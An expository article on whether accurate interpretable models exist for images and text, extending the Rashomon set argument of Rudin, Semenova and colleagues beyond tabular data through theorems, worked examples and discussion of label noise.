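# Do accurate interpretable models exist for images and text? Extending the Rashomon set argument beyond tabular data

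## The Rashomon set and the case for interpretable models on tabular data

Interpretable machine learning studies predictive models that people can follow from input to output. The Rashomon set argument, which Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, Lesia Semenova and colleagues have developed since 2018, gives a reason to expect that such models can predict about as well as complicated ones on many problems, despite a widespread belief that they must predict worse. When a great many different models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

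A *model* here is a function that takes a description of a case, such as a loan applicant's credit history, and returns a prediction, such as whether the applicant will default. A *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. A *model class* is the set of functions a training method can choose from, such as all decision trees of depth five. Training means searching this class for a model with low average loss on past cases. The test data, which are cases held back from training, then show how well the chosen model predicts.

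*Tabular data* come in rows and columns, and each column already has a meaning, such as age or income. *Raw data* consist of entries that mean little on their own, such as the pixels of a photograph or the word tokens of a text.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, because what people can follow depends on the domain. An *interpretable model* usually has a restricted form that lets people see how it reaches a prediction without a second model to explain it. Her example is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone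 else. Its error rates on the county's data are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use, which takes more than 130 factors.

A *black box* is a model, usually a deep neural network, whose reasoning people cannot follow by inspecting it. Many researchers keep the black box and add a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after training. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. Her objection matters in practice only if an accurate interpretable model is available.

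### Breiman's observation

The case for interpretable models on tabular data starts from the *Rashomon effect*, a term that now means the existence of many different models that predict about equally well on the same data. Leo Breiman named the effect in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In one of his examples, an analyst wants the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three possible equations of this kind, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also found that removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from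 different random starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Breiman did not take the effect as good news for simple models. In the same paper he held that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and he compared single decision trees with random forests, which let some 50 or 100 trees vote. The forest had the lower error on all ten of his datasets. The gap varied a good deal, however. On a diabetes dataset with eight variables the forest got 24.2% of cases wrong and the single tree 25.3%. On handwritten digits, given as grids of 16 by 16 pixels, the figures were 6.2% and 17.1%. (The gap was not confined to pixels: on a glass dataset with nine variables it was 22.0% against 30.4%.)

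Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers that Breiman confused decision trees with the trees his own algorithm could find. That algorithm, CART (1984), builds a tree by rules of thumb without optimising the whole tree, so it may have missed a small, accurate tree. She also cites Bruce Hoadley's reply, which was printed with Breiman's paper. Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported that all his models with 27 to 36 applicant characteristics performed the same on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought Hoadley's case was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy tabular data.

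### The set and its reference model

To reason about the effect, one needs to say which models count as "about equally good". Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* of a model class as

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ }

Here F is the model class and f is any model in it. L(f) is the average loss of f on the training data, and f\* is the model in F with the lowest loss. The *tolerance* θ ≥ 0 is how much more loss than f\* a model may have and still belong to the set. If the best tree in a class gets 28% of the training cases wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every tree in the class with an error of up to 29%.

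The *reference model*, f\* in this formula, is the model whose loss sets the standard. It need not be the best model on the training data. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) fixes it in advance and independently of the sample. It could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to judge injuries. Rudin's 2018 paper instead uses the accuracy of boosted decision trees, a strong black box that adds up many small trees, as the standard.

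The choice of reference model determines what membership in the Rashomon set shows. If the reference model is the best decision tree of depth four, the set contains trees nearly as accurate as that one, but a neural network may still be more accurate than all of them. An interpretable model's membership is evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only when the reference model is about as accurate as the best black box.

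### Rudin's argument

Rudin made the argument informally in a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Because data are finite, many functions may come close to the lowest loss while making different predictions. If this set of functions is large and varied, it probably contains some that a simpler function can approximate well. The simpler function would have nearly the same loss, so it would belong to the set too. An accurate interpretable model therefore often exists, and there is reason to expect one before searching for it.

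The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. A very large set can still contain only complicated functions, unless simple functions lie close to complicated ones throughout the class. Semenova, Rudin and Parr made that condition an explicit assumption and proved a theorem from it. Rudin hedged, writing that she suspected large Rashomon sets were common and that interpretable models should turn up across domains if the theory held. Even when a simple model exists, finding the best short rule list or small tree is computationally hard, which is one reason why a failed search with an old algorithm is only weak evidence that no such model exists.

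Measuring the size of a Rashomon set directly is also difficult, so researchers look for indirect evidence. If methods that build quite different kinds of function all reach about the same accuracy, the set is probably large. Semenova and colleagues therefore advise running several standard methods first, which takes little computation, and starting the more demanding search for an interpretable model if the scores are close.

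### The FICO credit data

The main example comes from a 2018 competition by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. The dataset has 23 variables about people's credit histories, and the task is to predict who will default on a loan. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, because they did not expect an interpretable model to do well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on these data. AUC, in the last column, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

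| Method | Test accuracy | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 0.727 | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 0.806 |

The AUC figures have margins of 0.017 to 0.028 over ten test folds, so six of the seven methods are hard to tell apart, and only the random forest looks a little worse. The two highest scores, in the last two rows, belong to simple models. Logistic regression is a weighted sum of the variables, passed through a fixed curve to give a probability. Chen, Lin and colleagues built the two-layer model for the competition and presented it in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). It won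 FICO's recognition award. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes the model as resembling a small neural network in which every hidden node is a meaningful subscale that a person can inspect.

Still simpler models come close. Rudin and colleagues show a decision tree with seven leaves, so at most six questions in all, that gets about 72% right on both training and test data; a modern tree optimiser found it in 8.1 seconds. They also fitted a sparse *generalised additive model*. Such a model has the form

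score = w + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where w is a constant and each f is a curve over one variable alone, so that a reader can plot every part of the model on paper. With 11 variables it reached a test accuracy of 0.723 and an AUC of 0.790. The tree works through combinations of variables and the additive model has no combinations at all, yet their accuracy is nearly the same.

The models also rely on different variables. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici define *model reliance* as a model's loss with one variable scrambled, divided by its original loss. A value of 1 means that the model does not use the variable, and 2 means that its loss doubles. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss by 18% for boosted trees but by only 1% for the two-layer model. Logistic regression depended most on the share of revolving credit in use (23%), a variable that made no measurable difference to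 the two-layer model. The two-layer model depended most on the number of credit inquiries in the last six months (8%, compared with 1% for both boosted trees and the support vector machine). An analyst who saw only one of these models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which facts predict default.

This is a single, favourable dataset. Chen, Lin and colleagues stressed that each of the 23 variables was itself interpretable, and that most algorithms perform almost alike on such data. Rudin and colleagues report extremely similar results on many other tabular datasets. They also mention that researchers who wanted tabular problems on which algorithms differ had to compile special collections of "hard" ones, which suggests that exceptions are uncommon.

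### Listing the good models

A tie between seven methods is indirect evidence of a large Rashomon set, but for some simple model classes researchers can now compute the set itself. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list every member of the set for small decision trees. This is difficult because there are so many possible trees, more than 9 × 10²⁰ with ten yes-or-no variables and a depth of at most four. TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, and first finds the tree with the lowest score. It then admits every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the lowest, whereas Semenova's tolerance is a fixed amount. While growing a tree, the algorithm computes the lowest score the tree could reach if every unfinished branch classified its cases as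 well as possible. If that score is above the threshold, TreeFARMS discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

The resulting sets can be enormous. For the COMPAS data, with a small leaf penalty and a tolerance of 15%, the set has about 10¹² trees. Sampling finds far fewer trees. On the Monk2 benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ good trees in 46 seconds, while a standard Bayesian sampler found 488 distinct trees in the same time.

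Such counts overstate the variety of models, because two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and classify every case identically. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) compares the trees in TreeFARMS sets with the distinct logical formulas they represent, and reports many duplicates on the four datasets it examines.

Good additive models cannot be listed one by one, because their curves can vary continuously. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) divide each variable into fixed bins. The coefficients of the good models then form a single convex region, and the algorithm fits the largest ellipsoid it can inside that region. A doctor or loan officer who redraws a curve can immediately check whether the edited model is still among the good ones.

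Computing time remains a limit even for trees. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) notes that TreeFARMS users restrict tree depth and the variables to keep computation manageable, which can exclude good trees, and offers a faster approximation named RESPLIT. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a search that can be stopped at any time and still give a usable set. The newest method, in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), took 35 seconds on a dataset of 5,000 rows, compared with 43 minutes for RESPLIT and 34 hours for SORTeD. None of the trees that RESPLIT returned for that dataset were in the intended Rashomon set, so a fast approximation needs checking before anyone treats its output as the set.

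### Where the claim stops

Rudin and colleagues' main claim concerns tabular problems with noisy outcomes, where two applicants with the same recorded history may still have different outcomes. They think this *label noise* is one cause of large Rashomon sets, because it leads analysts to use simpler model classes, in which a larger share of models performs well. They add that if a complicated function determines every label without randomness, the Rashomon set can be extremely small, and the argument then gives no reason to expect it to contain a simple model.

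Images and text may be closer to that case. Rudin wrote in 2025 that computer vision and language are non-noisy problems, in the sense that a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. The symptom of a large Rashomon set is also weaker there, since neural networks built around the structure of the data clearly do better than other methods.

Tabular columns also differ from pixels in that each one usually means something on its own. A seven-leaf tree over credit variables is readable because each split tests something a loan officer already understands. In a seven-leaf tree over pixels, each split would test whether one pixel is brighter than some value, so being short wouldn't make the tree readable. As Rudin put it in 2018, "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". She still expected that accurate interpretable models could exist for images, provided that someone first worked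 out what "interpretable" should mean for them.

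## The existence theorem and its assumptions on pixels and words

Semenova, Rudin and Parr's *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), a revision of their 2019 study, contains the theorem that formalizes Rudin's informal argument. The theorem applies to any data that meets its assumptions, so it does not exclude images or text. However, one of the assumptions is hard to satisfy when the inputs are pixels.

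### Volume, ratio and a random draw

The *Rashomon volume* is the size of the Rashomon set. If a class is finite and all its models count equally, the volume is the number of models in the set. If the models have continuous parameters, it is a geometric volume, and an analyst can weight some models more than others. The *Rashomon ratio* is the volume of the set divided by the volume of the whole class. If 500 of the 100,000 trees in a class are within the tolerance, the volume is 500 and the ratio is 0.5%.

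Semenova and colleagues first work through an artificial case in which the ratio has a direct use. Call the complex class F₂ and the simple class F₁, and suppose that F₁ is a random draw of N models from F₂. Each draw lands in the Rashomon set with a probability equal to the ratio r, so the chance that all N draws miss is roughly (1 − r)^N. This chance is at most ε if

r ≥ 1 − ε^(1/N)

With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053% is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. With 1,000 simple models, the ratio must be 0.53%.

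The theorem guarantees accuracy if the simple class, F₁, contains at least one model whose true error is within γ of the lowest true error in F₂. In that case, with probability at least 1 − ε, the lowest training error in F₁ exceeds the lowest true error in F₂ by no more than γ + √(ln(1/ε)/2n), where n is the number of training cases. With 10,000 cases and ε at 1%, the square-root term is 1.5 percentage points. The analyst can therefore search only F₁ and lose little accuracy, without knowing which of its models is within γ.

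Nobody picks a simple class at random, and the ratios in real data are far too small for this calculation to work. The largest ratios Semenova and colleagues found, measured among trees of depth seven, were around 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%. It would take about 10⁴⁰ randomly drawn simple models to hit a set that small. The measured ratios may understate the effect, because the class includes a vast number of worthless trees and because correlated features shrink the ratio. Even so, the case for simple models has to rest on where they lie within the complex class, because their number alone is not enough.

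### The packing theorem

The main theorem drops the random draw and assumes that simple models are spread throughout the complex class. It measures the distance between two models by the difference between their outputs, so two models are close if they give nearly the same answers, however different they look inside. The assumptions are:

- The training cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the loss on a single case never exceeds some bound b.
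- Every model in F₁ also belongs to F₂.
- The loss is *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if two models lie a distance d apart, their losses on any case differ by at most K × d.
- Every model in the Rashomon set of F₂ has some model from F₁ within a distance δ.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of radius δ. A ball is the collection of all models in F₂ within δ of a given centre.

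The argument then takes four steps. The first is to choose as many models as possible from the Rashomon set so that every two are more than 2δ apart. Their number is the *packing number*, B. The second is to draw a ball of radius δ around each chosen model. The balls cannot overlap, because their centres are too far apart. Third, by the fourth assumption, each ball contains at least one model from F₁, and these B models are all different because the balls do not overlap. Fourth, a simple model in a ball has a loss at most Kδ above that of the centre. If the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, so does the simple model. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls and so contains more simple models.

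The theorem also includes a standard result from learning theory that these simple models will do about as well on new data as on the training data. The gap is at most 2K·Rₙ(F₁) + b√(ln(2/ε)/2n), where Rₙ(F₁), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the simple class can fit random labels.

The fourth step depends on the tolerance θ. If K = 1, δ = 0.01 and θ = 0.05, any centre whose loss is within 0.04 of the best has its entire ball inside the Rashomon set, but a centre closer to the edge may have a simple neighbour just outside it. Whatever the size of the set, it contains at least one simple model whenever Kδ is no larger than θ, because the best model in F₂ has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most Kδ higher. A large set adds more simple models, but the existence of the first depends on the assumption that F₁ comes close to every good model in F₂, which is the assumption to check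 on raw data.

(The error rate does not strictly meet the Lipschitz condition, because the loss on a case jumps from 0 to 1 when a score crosses the decision threshold. For yes-or-no models the same reasoning works on average. If two models disagree on 3% of the training cases, their error rates differ by at most three percentage points.)

Approximation theory, the study of how well one kind of function can imitate another, offers some support for the assumption. Semenova and colleagues (2019) list several such results, including one for functions of d variables that do not change too abruptly. A function that is constant on each of N cells of a fixed partition, much like a decision tree, can approximate them with an error of at most a constant times N^(−1/d). Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many cells, which is a factor of about 8 million for the 23 variables of the FICO credit data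 and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image. The bound covers the worst case, and the functions that matter for real images may be much easier to approximate. Still, the general mathematics cannot show that small trees over pixels come close to good image classifiers. It is little help for 23 variables either, where the real support comes from experiments in which small trees predict about as well as anything else.

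### The Rashomon curve

Semenova and colleagues also tested how the ratio changes as a class grows. They used 38 classification datasets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository and decision trees of depths one to seven. At each depth they estimated the ratio from 250,000 sampled trees for every split of the data, with a tolerance of five percentage points. They plotted the ratio on a logarithmic scale against the lowest training error at that depth.

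The resulting *Rashomon curve* is shaped like the Greek capital Γ. As the trees get deeper, the error at first falls while the ratio stays about the same or rises, forming the horizontal stroke. Then the ratio drops steeply while the error hardly changes, forming the vertical stroke. The corner between them, the *Rashomon elbow*, marks the simplest class that fits the data about as well as the largest class. In these experiments, trees at the elbow had test errors as low as those of deeper trees, and sometimes lower. For 14 regression datasets, the team used polynomials of degree one to eight in three derived features and an exact formula for the volume. All 52 datasets showed the curve, though some showed only part of it.

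Some of this regularity is unsurprising. The number of possible trees grows so fast with depth that the ratio falls once extra depth stops reducing the error, even while the number of good trees keeps rising. A result of 52 out of 52 is therefore weaker evidence for simple models than it sounds. The depth of the elbow is more informative, since it often comes early, at three or four or even one.

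All but one of the datasets are tabular, and most of the classification sets have between 15 and 25 features. The exception consists of images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Even very shallow trees fit it well, because this pair of digits is unusually easy to tell apart. The digits sit in the centre of the frame, so a one normally has ink in the middle and a zero does not, and a test on a single central pixel separates most of them.

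Semenova and colleagues warn that trees of depth seven may not represent other model classes well on images. They give the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters across an image, as an example of a specialised model that does better on vision tasks. In their account, MNIST had reached the vertical stroke, because many methods scored close to 100%. More complex models kept improving on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so it was perhaps still on the horizontal stroke. Their theory gives no guarantee for datasets on that stroke.

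In all the datasets with a large ratio, five standard methods reached training accuracies within about 5% of each other. But methods sometimes also performed similarly on datasets where the measured ratio was small, so similar performance on an image task would not prove that the Rashomon set is large.

### One bright pixel

A constructed example shows how the closeness assumption can fail on pixels. Half the images are blank, and each of the others has a single bright pixel at a random position among 784. The task is to tell the two kinds apart.

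Let F₁ be the set of depth-five decision trees in which every split tests one pixel. A tree can test five pixels along the path where every tested pixel is dark. If one of the five is bright, the tree can correctly classify the image as having a bright pixel. If all five are dark, the image could be blank or could have its bright pixel at any of the other 779 places, and the best guess is "blank". The tree therefore identifies 5/784, or 0.6%, of the bright-pixel images, which raises its accuracy from 50% to about 50.3%. No other tree of that depth does better. A tree would have to test 706 pixels along the all-dark path to reach 95% accuracy.

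The rule "is any pixel bright?" scores 100%, and anyone can understand it.

Now let F₂ be the trees that may test as many pixels as they like, and set the tolerance at five percentage points. The perfect rule belongs to F₂, as a tree that checks all 784 pixels. So does every rule that skips up to 78 of them, and each of these has an error below 5%. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose which 78 pixels to skip, so the Rashomon set contains an enormous number of models that really do give different answers. Not one of them is a shallow tree. The nearest depth-five tree disagrees with the perfect rule on 49.7% of the images, which makes δ about ten times the tolerance. No ball of that radius fits inside the Rashomon set, and the theorem gives no guarantee. (The ratio gives a better warning than the count here. As a share of all possible ways to label the 785 distinct images, the set is smaller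 than 10⁻¹²⁰.)

The problem is the choice of F₁. If the data included the image's total brightness as a column, a tree with a single split would solve the task. Logistic regression on the raw pixels would also solve it by giving every pixel the same weight. An analyst who first ran several standard methods would see 50% accuracy from shallow trees and 100% from logistic regression, and would rightly conclude that shallow trees over pixels would not work.

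Text has the same problem if the columns are word positions. Suppose messages are 200 words long and half of them contain the word "prize" once, at a random position. A tree that checks five positions for the word finds 2.5% of those messages and classifies about 51% of all messages correctly. If a column records whether "prize" occurs anywhere, a tree can classify every message with one split. Such columns are easy to make for text because a word keeps much of its meaning wherever it appears. The equivalent for photographs would be a column for "wheel" or "beak", and computing that column is itself a hard vision problem.

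Real photographs are less extreme than this example because objects cover many neighbouring pixels, so a few tests would pick up some information. The example proves only that the assumption can fail badly even when a readable rule exists. So neither the theorem nor the failure of small trees settles whether accurate interpretable models exist for images.

### Simple classes and readable models

In the theorem, F₁ is "simpler" than F₂ in a technical sense, such as having fewer members or a smaller VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. None of these measures depends on whether a person can understand the models. Semenova and colleagues choose readable examples, such as linear models with a few whole-number coefficients within the class of all linear models, but the proof would also work for a small class of models that nobody could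 understand.

Another approximation result on their list shows that a function can be simple without being interpretable. Any function with values between m and M has an approximation that takes only N different values and is never off by more than (M − m)/(2N). Ten values bring the error down to 5% of the range, regardless of the number of variables. The construction divides the range of outputs into ten bands and groups together all inputs whose output falls in the same band. For an image classifier, each group would be a collection of pictures as hard to describe as the classifier itself, so the approximation would be no easier to understand than the original.

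### Weights and functions

The theorem uses a distance between functions, but a neural network is specified by its weights, and two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections does not change the output. In a network of *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input on unchanged, multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten also leaves the output the same. Semenova and colleagues give a tabular example in which a linear model has one coefficient for age in years and another for age in days, so it can express the same prediction in infinitely many ways. A volume in the space of weights therefore counts some functions many times, and a different parameterization of the same functions can increase or decrease that volume.

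Their remedy is the *pattern Rashomon ratio*, which counts distinct sets of predictions on the training data. They prove that as a model class grows, this ratio approaches a number that depends only on the tolerance and the number of training cases. A class that can produce every possible labelling has a best training error of zero, so its Rashomon set contains every labelling with few enough mistakes, whatever the true labels are. For 1,000 cases and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is below 10⁻²¹⁴, even if the labels are random. Large neural networks often reach zero training error. To the extent that they could do so with any labels, the pattern ratio cannot be used to distinguish an easy problem from an impossible one.

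Continuous weights also make a class infinite. In *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, Coupkova and Boutin (2024) define the ratio for such classes as the probability that a model drawn at random lands in the Rashomon set. This requires a rule for drawing models, and they acknowledge that the choice is largely arbitrary and that one can adapt it to the problem to make the ratio larger.

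They calculate the ratio for linear classifiers that separate two bell-shaped clouds of points, each with a standard deviation of 1, at a tolerance of 0.05. The ratio approaches 1 when the clouds are very far apart, because almost any classifier works. It is also 1 when the clouds coincide, because all classifiers then perform equally badly. It is lowest at a distance of about two, where it is roughly 0.36 with one variable and 0.18 with two. A large ratio can thus mean either that the problem is easy or that no classifier in the class performs well on it, and only the reference model's accuracy distinguishes the two cases.

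When the ratio has no formula, Coupkova and Boutin estimate it by sampling models and counting the good ones. A thousand samples put the estimate within 0.05 of the true ratio with at least 98% probability. That margin is fine for a ratio of 0.36 but useless for a very small one. At a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰, it would take about ten billion samples to expect one good model.

Coupkova and Boutin also prove a lower bound on the ratio for two-layer ReLU networks with random starting weights. On Iris, a tabular dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, the bound is of the order of 10⁻¹⁰. They find this encouraging compared with the ratio of about 10⁻³⁹ that Semenova and colleagues measured, and a tighter bound might be higher still. The comparison is loose, because the two figures come from different model classes, data and ways of drawing models. Their aim was to reduce training, since an analyst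 can draw networks at random and keep the best one if the ratio is large enough. A network found this way is as much a black box as a trained one. For images, they mention reports that untrained networks can detect faces, which might reflect a large ratio, but they know of no work on the connection.

### Existence without a method

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) uses a textbook result to show that a readable model can exist and still be hard to find. The example is a rule over n yes-or-no variables that answers "yes" if a case meets every condition on at least one of three lists. A doctor could easily read such a rule. But even if one rule of this form labels the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of the same form in a reasonable (polynomial) time, unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem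 that most experts believe to be different, are the same.

An algorithm can, however, quickly find an equally accurate model in another form. Every three-list rule is equivalent to a long chain of clauses that must all be true, each of the form "u or v or w" with one condition from each list. The algorithm treats every possible clause as a new variable and learns which ones to keep. With n original variables, there are (2n)³ possible clauses, or 64,000 when n is 20. The resulting model is accurate but may contain a great many clauses, and an analyst who saw only this version could easily believe that the problem had no short solution.

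One hope is to take a neural network that already performs well and gradually make it readable. Timur Garipov and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple curve of low loss often joins two separately trained networks, so the good networks seem to form long connected valleys. One could move along such a valley until all the outgoing weights of some unit reach zero, delete that unit, and repeat until no more units can be removed. At each point, the second derivatives of the loss indicate which directions leave it nearly unchanged.

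The valley is a place to look for readable networks, but no theorem guarantees that it contains any. It may also not be a smooth surface that the usual tools of geometry can follow. For the loss x²y², for example, the lowest points form two crossing lines. Deleting units also makes a network smaller without giving the remaining units a meaning, so the search could succeed in shrinking the network and still end with a black box.

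### Interpretability as a constraint

Dziugaite and colleagues also offer a way to reason about accuracy without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can judge each model in a class H as interpretable or not, and that this judgement does not depend on the training data. The interpretable models form a subclass, H_I, and requiring interpretability means searching H_I instead of H. The judgement can be informal. In one of their examples, people look at the image regions that most influence a network's output, and H_I consists of the networks whose regions they find sensible. H_I is still a definite subclass, though it would be hard to describe mathematically.

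A trained model's error has two parts. The *approximation error* is the lowest true error that any model in the class achieves. The *estimation error* is the extra error from having to choose a model using limited data. Moving from H to H_I cannot reduce the approximation error, because every model in H_I is also in H. It may reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class has less room to overfit. If the approximation error rises from 5% to 6% while the estimation error falls from 4% to 2%, the total error falls from 9% to 8%, and the interpretable model is more accurate. If the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls, the interpretable model is less accurate.

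The packing theorem covers the case in which the approximation error hardly rises. In the bright-pixel example, it rises by 49.7 percentage points if H_I is the set of depth-five trees over pixels, and does not rise if H_I includes the test for any bright pixel. The increase in error from requiring interpretability for images therefore depends on the proposed subclass.

The framework suggests why small classes may help less on images and text than on credit data. When training cases are plentiful relative to the flexibility of H, the estimation error is small in either class, so any rise in approximation error directly lowers accuracy. The bound on estimation error can also favour the larger class. It is usually proportional to √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class and m the number of training cases, but Dziugaite and colleagues point out that it can shrink to the order of C/m, which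 is much smaller, if the class can reach almost zero error. Ignoring constants, suppose there are 100,000 training cases and the capacity is 1,000 for H and 100 for H_I. If H can reach almost zero error and H_I cannot, the bound is about 1% for H and about 3% for H_I, even though H_I has a tenth of the capacity. The statistical advantage of a simple class therefore depends partly on whether any model can get close to zero error, which label noise prevents.

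## Label noise and whether images and text have enough of it

The packing theorem yields many simple models when the Rashomon set is large, but it does not explain why some problems have a large set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces large sets to label noise. If noise makes simple models competitive, the argument extends to images and text only where their labels are noisy enough.

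### From noisy labels to a simpler model class

The explanation has four steps, and the third is a decision by a human analyst.

First, noise makes the loss more variable. Semenova and colleagues mainly study *uniform label noise*, in which each yes-or-no label flips independently with the same probability r, below one half. The loss on a single case is 0 or 1, so a model with error rate L has a loss variance of L(1 − L). A model that gets 10% of clean labels wrong has a variance of 0.09. If 30% of the labels flip, its error rate rises to 34% and its variance to 0.224. They prove that the variance also rises when some cases are noisier than others, and when two classes with bell-shaped distributions move closer together.

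Second, higher variance makes training performance a worse guide to performance on new cases. Suppose that M models have a true error within the tolerance of the best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of each of them exceeds its training error by at most

(2/3n) ln(M/δ) + √((2σ²/n) ln(M/δ))

where n is the number of training cases and σ² is the largest loss variance among the M models. With a million good models, 1,000 training cases and δ at 1%, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.224 raises the bound from 7.0 to 10.3 percentage points. With a million training cases, the same noise raises it only from 0.18 to 0.29 points. Large collections of images or text therefore weaken this step, although a big neural network also brings a far larger M.

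In the third step, the analyst notices the gap between training and validation results and moves to a simpler model class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four datasets. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a check, selected shallower CART trees and boosted models with fewer trees as they added noise.

Finally, good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, because bad models multiply faster than good ones as a class expands. Semenova and colleagues found this pattern across 19 datasets, using trees of depths one to seven and linear models with one to four variables. They also proved it for decision trees, provided that every leaf of every good tree is right by a clear margin and that the data include enough useless features. When that share is high, the packing argument suggests that even simpler models may do nearly as well.

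The path is most likely to fail on images at the third step. This is the only step that compares simple and complex models on new data, and the analyst simplifies only if the simpler class does at least as well. If a deep network has the lowest validation error, the analyst has no reason to replace it. Simplifying may still not produce a readable model, because Semenova and colleagues count stronger regularisation, such as a heavier penalty on large weights, as a simpler class. They also mention other known remedies for noisy labels, including robust loss functions and stopping training early, but a vision researcher can use all of these methods and still have a black box.

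Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set without any decision by the analyst. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed all the good trees of depth four at each noise level. On average, noise increased both the number of good trees and the number of distinct sets of predictions they made. *Pattern diversity*, the average share of training cases on which two of these sets disagree, rose for most datasets. It stayed about the same for the FICO credit data and one other dataset, most likely because they were already noisy. The evidence that noise increases diversity is mainly experimental, because Semenova and colleagues prove that noise raises an upper bound on diversity but do not prove a lower bound.

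Good models for an easy image task cannot disagree often, because each is nearly always right. If two models each get at most 2% of cases wrong, they can disagree on at most 4%, since at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. But with a best error of 28% and a tolerance of one point, the theorem's upper bound on diversity is 43%. Models that give the same answers may still compute them in different ways, and one of those ways could be interpretable.

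### How noise narrows a gap in accuracy

One might expect uniform noise to raise every model's error by the same amount and leave the Rashomon set unchanged. It doesn't, because a flipped label turns some wrong answers into right ones. A model with error L on clean labels has an expected error on the flipped labels of

L(1 − r) + (1 − L)r = (1 − 2r)L + r

The r at the end is the same for every model, but the differences between models shrink to 1 − 2r times their original size. The table compares a perfect model with a simple one that gets 10% of clean labels wrong.

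| Share of labels flipped | Perfect model's error | Simple model's error | Gap, two classes | Gap, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 8 points | 9 points |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 6 points | 8 points |
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 4 points | 7 points |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 2 points | 6 points |

With a tolerance of five points, the simple model is outside the Rashomon set when the labels are clean but falls within it once a quarter of them are flipped. The perfect model is still more accurate at every noise level below one half.

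The last column extends the same calculation to many classes. If a noisy label is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong classes, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − rk/(k − 1). With two classes, a model's wrong answer is scored as right whenever the label flips. With 1,000 classes, this almost never happens, because the label would have to change to exactly the class the model guessed. At the same noise rate, an image dataset with many categories therefore keeps more of the gap than a yes-or-no credit problem.

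### Rudin's noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin classifies computer vision and natural language processing as non-noisy, because the input determines the label. In her view, noisy and non-noisy problems need such different methods that they are effectively separate, unnamed subfields of machine learning. Very complex neural networks dominate the non-noisy subfield, but she writes that they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. She concedes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for non-noisy problems.

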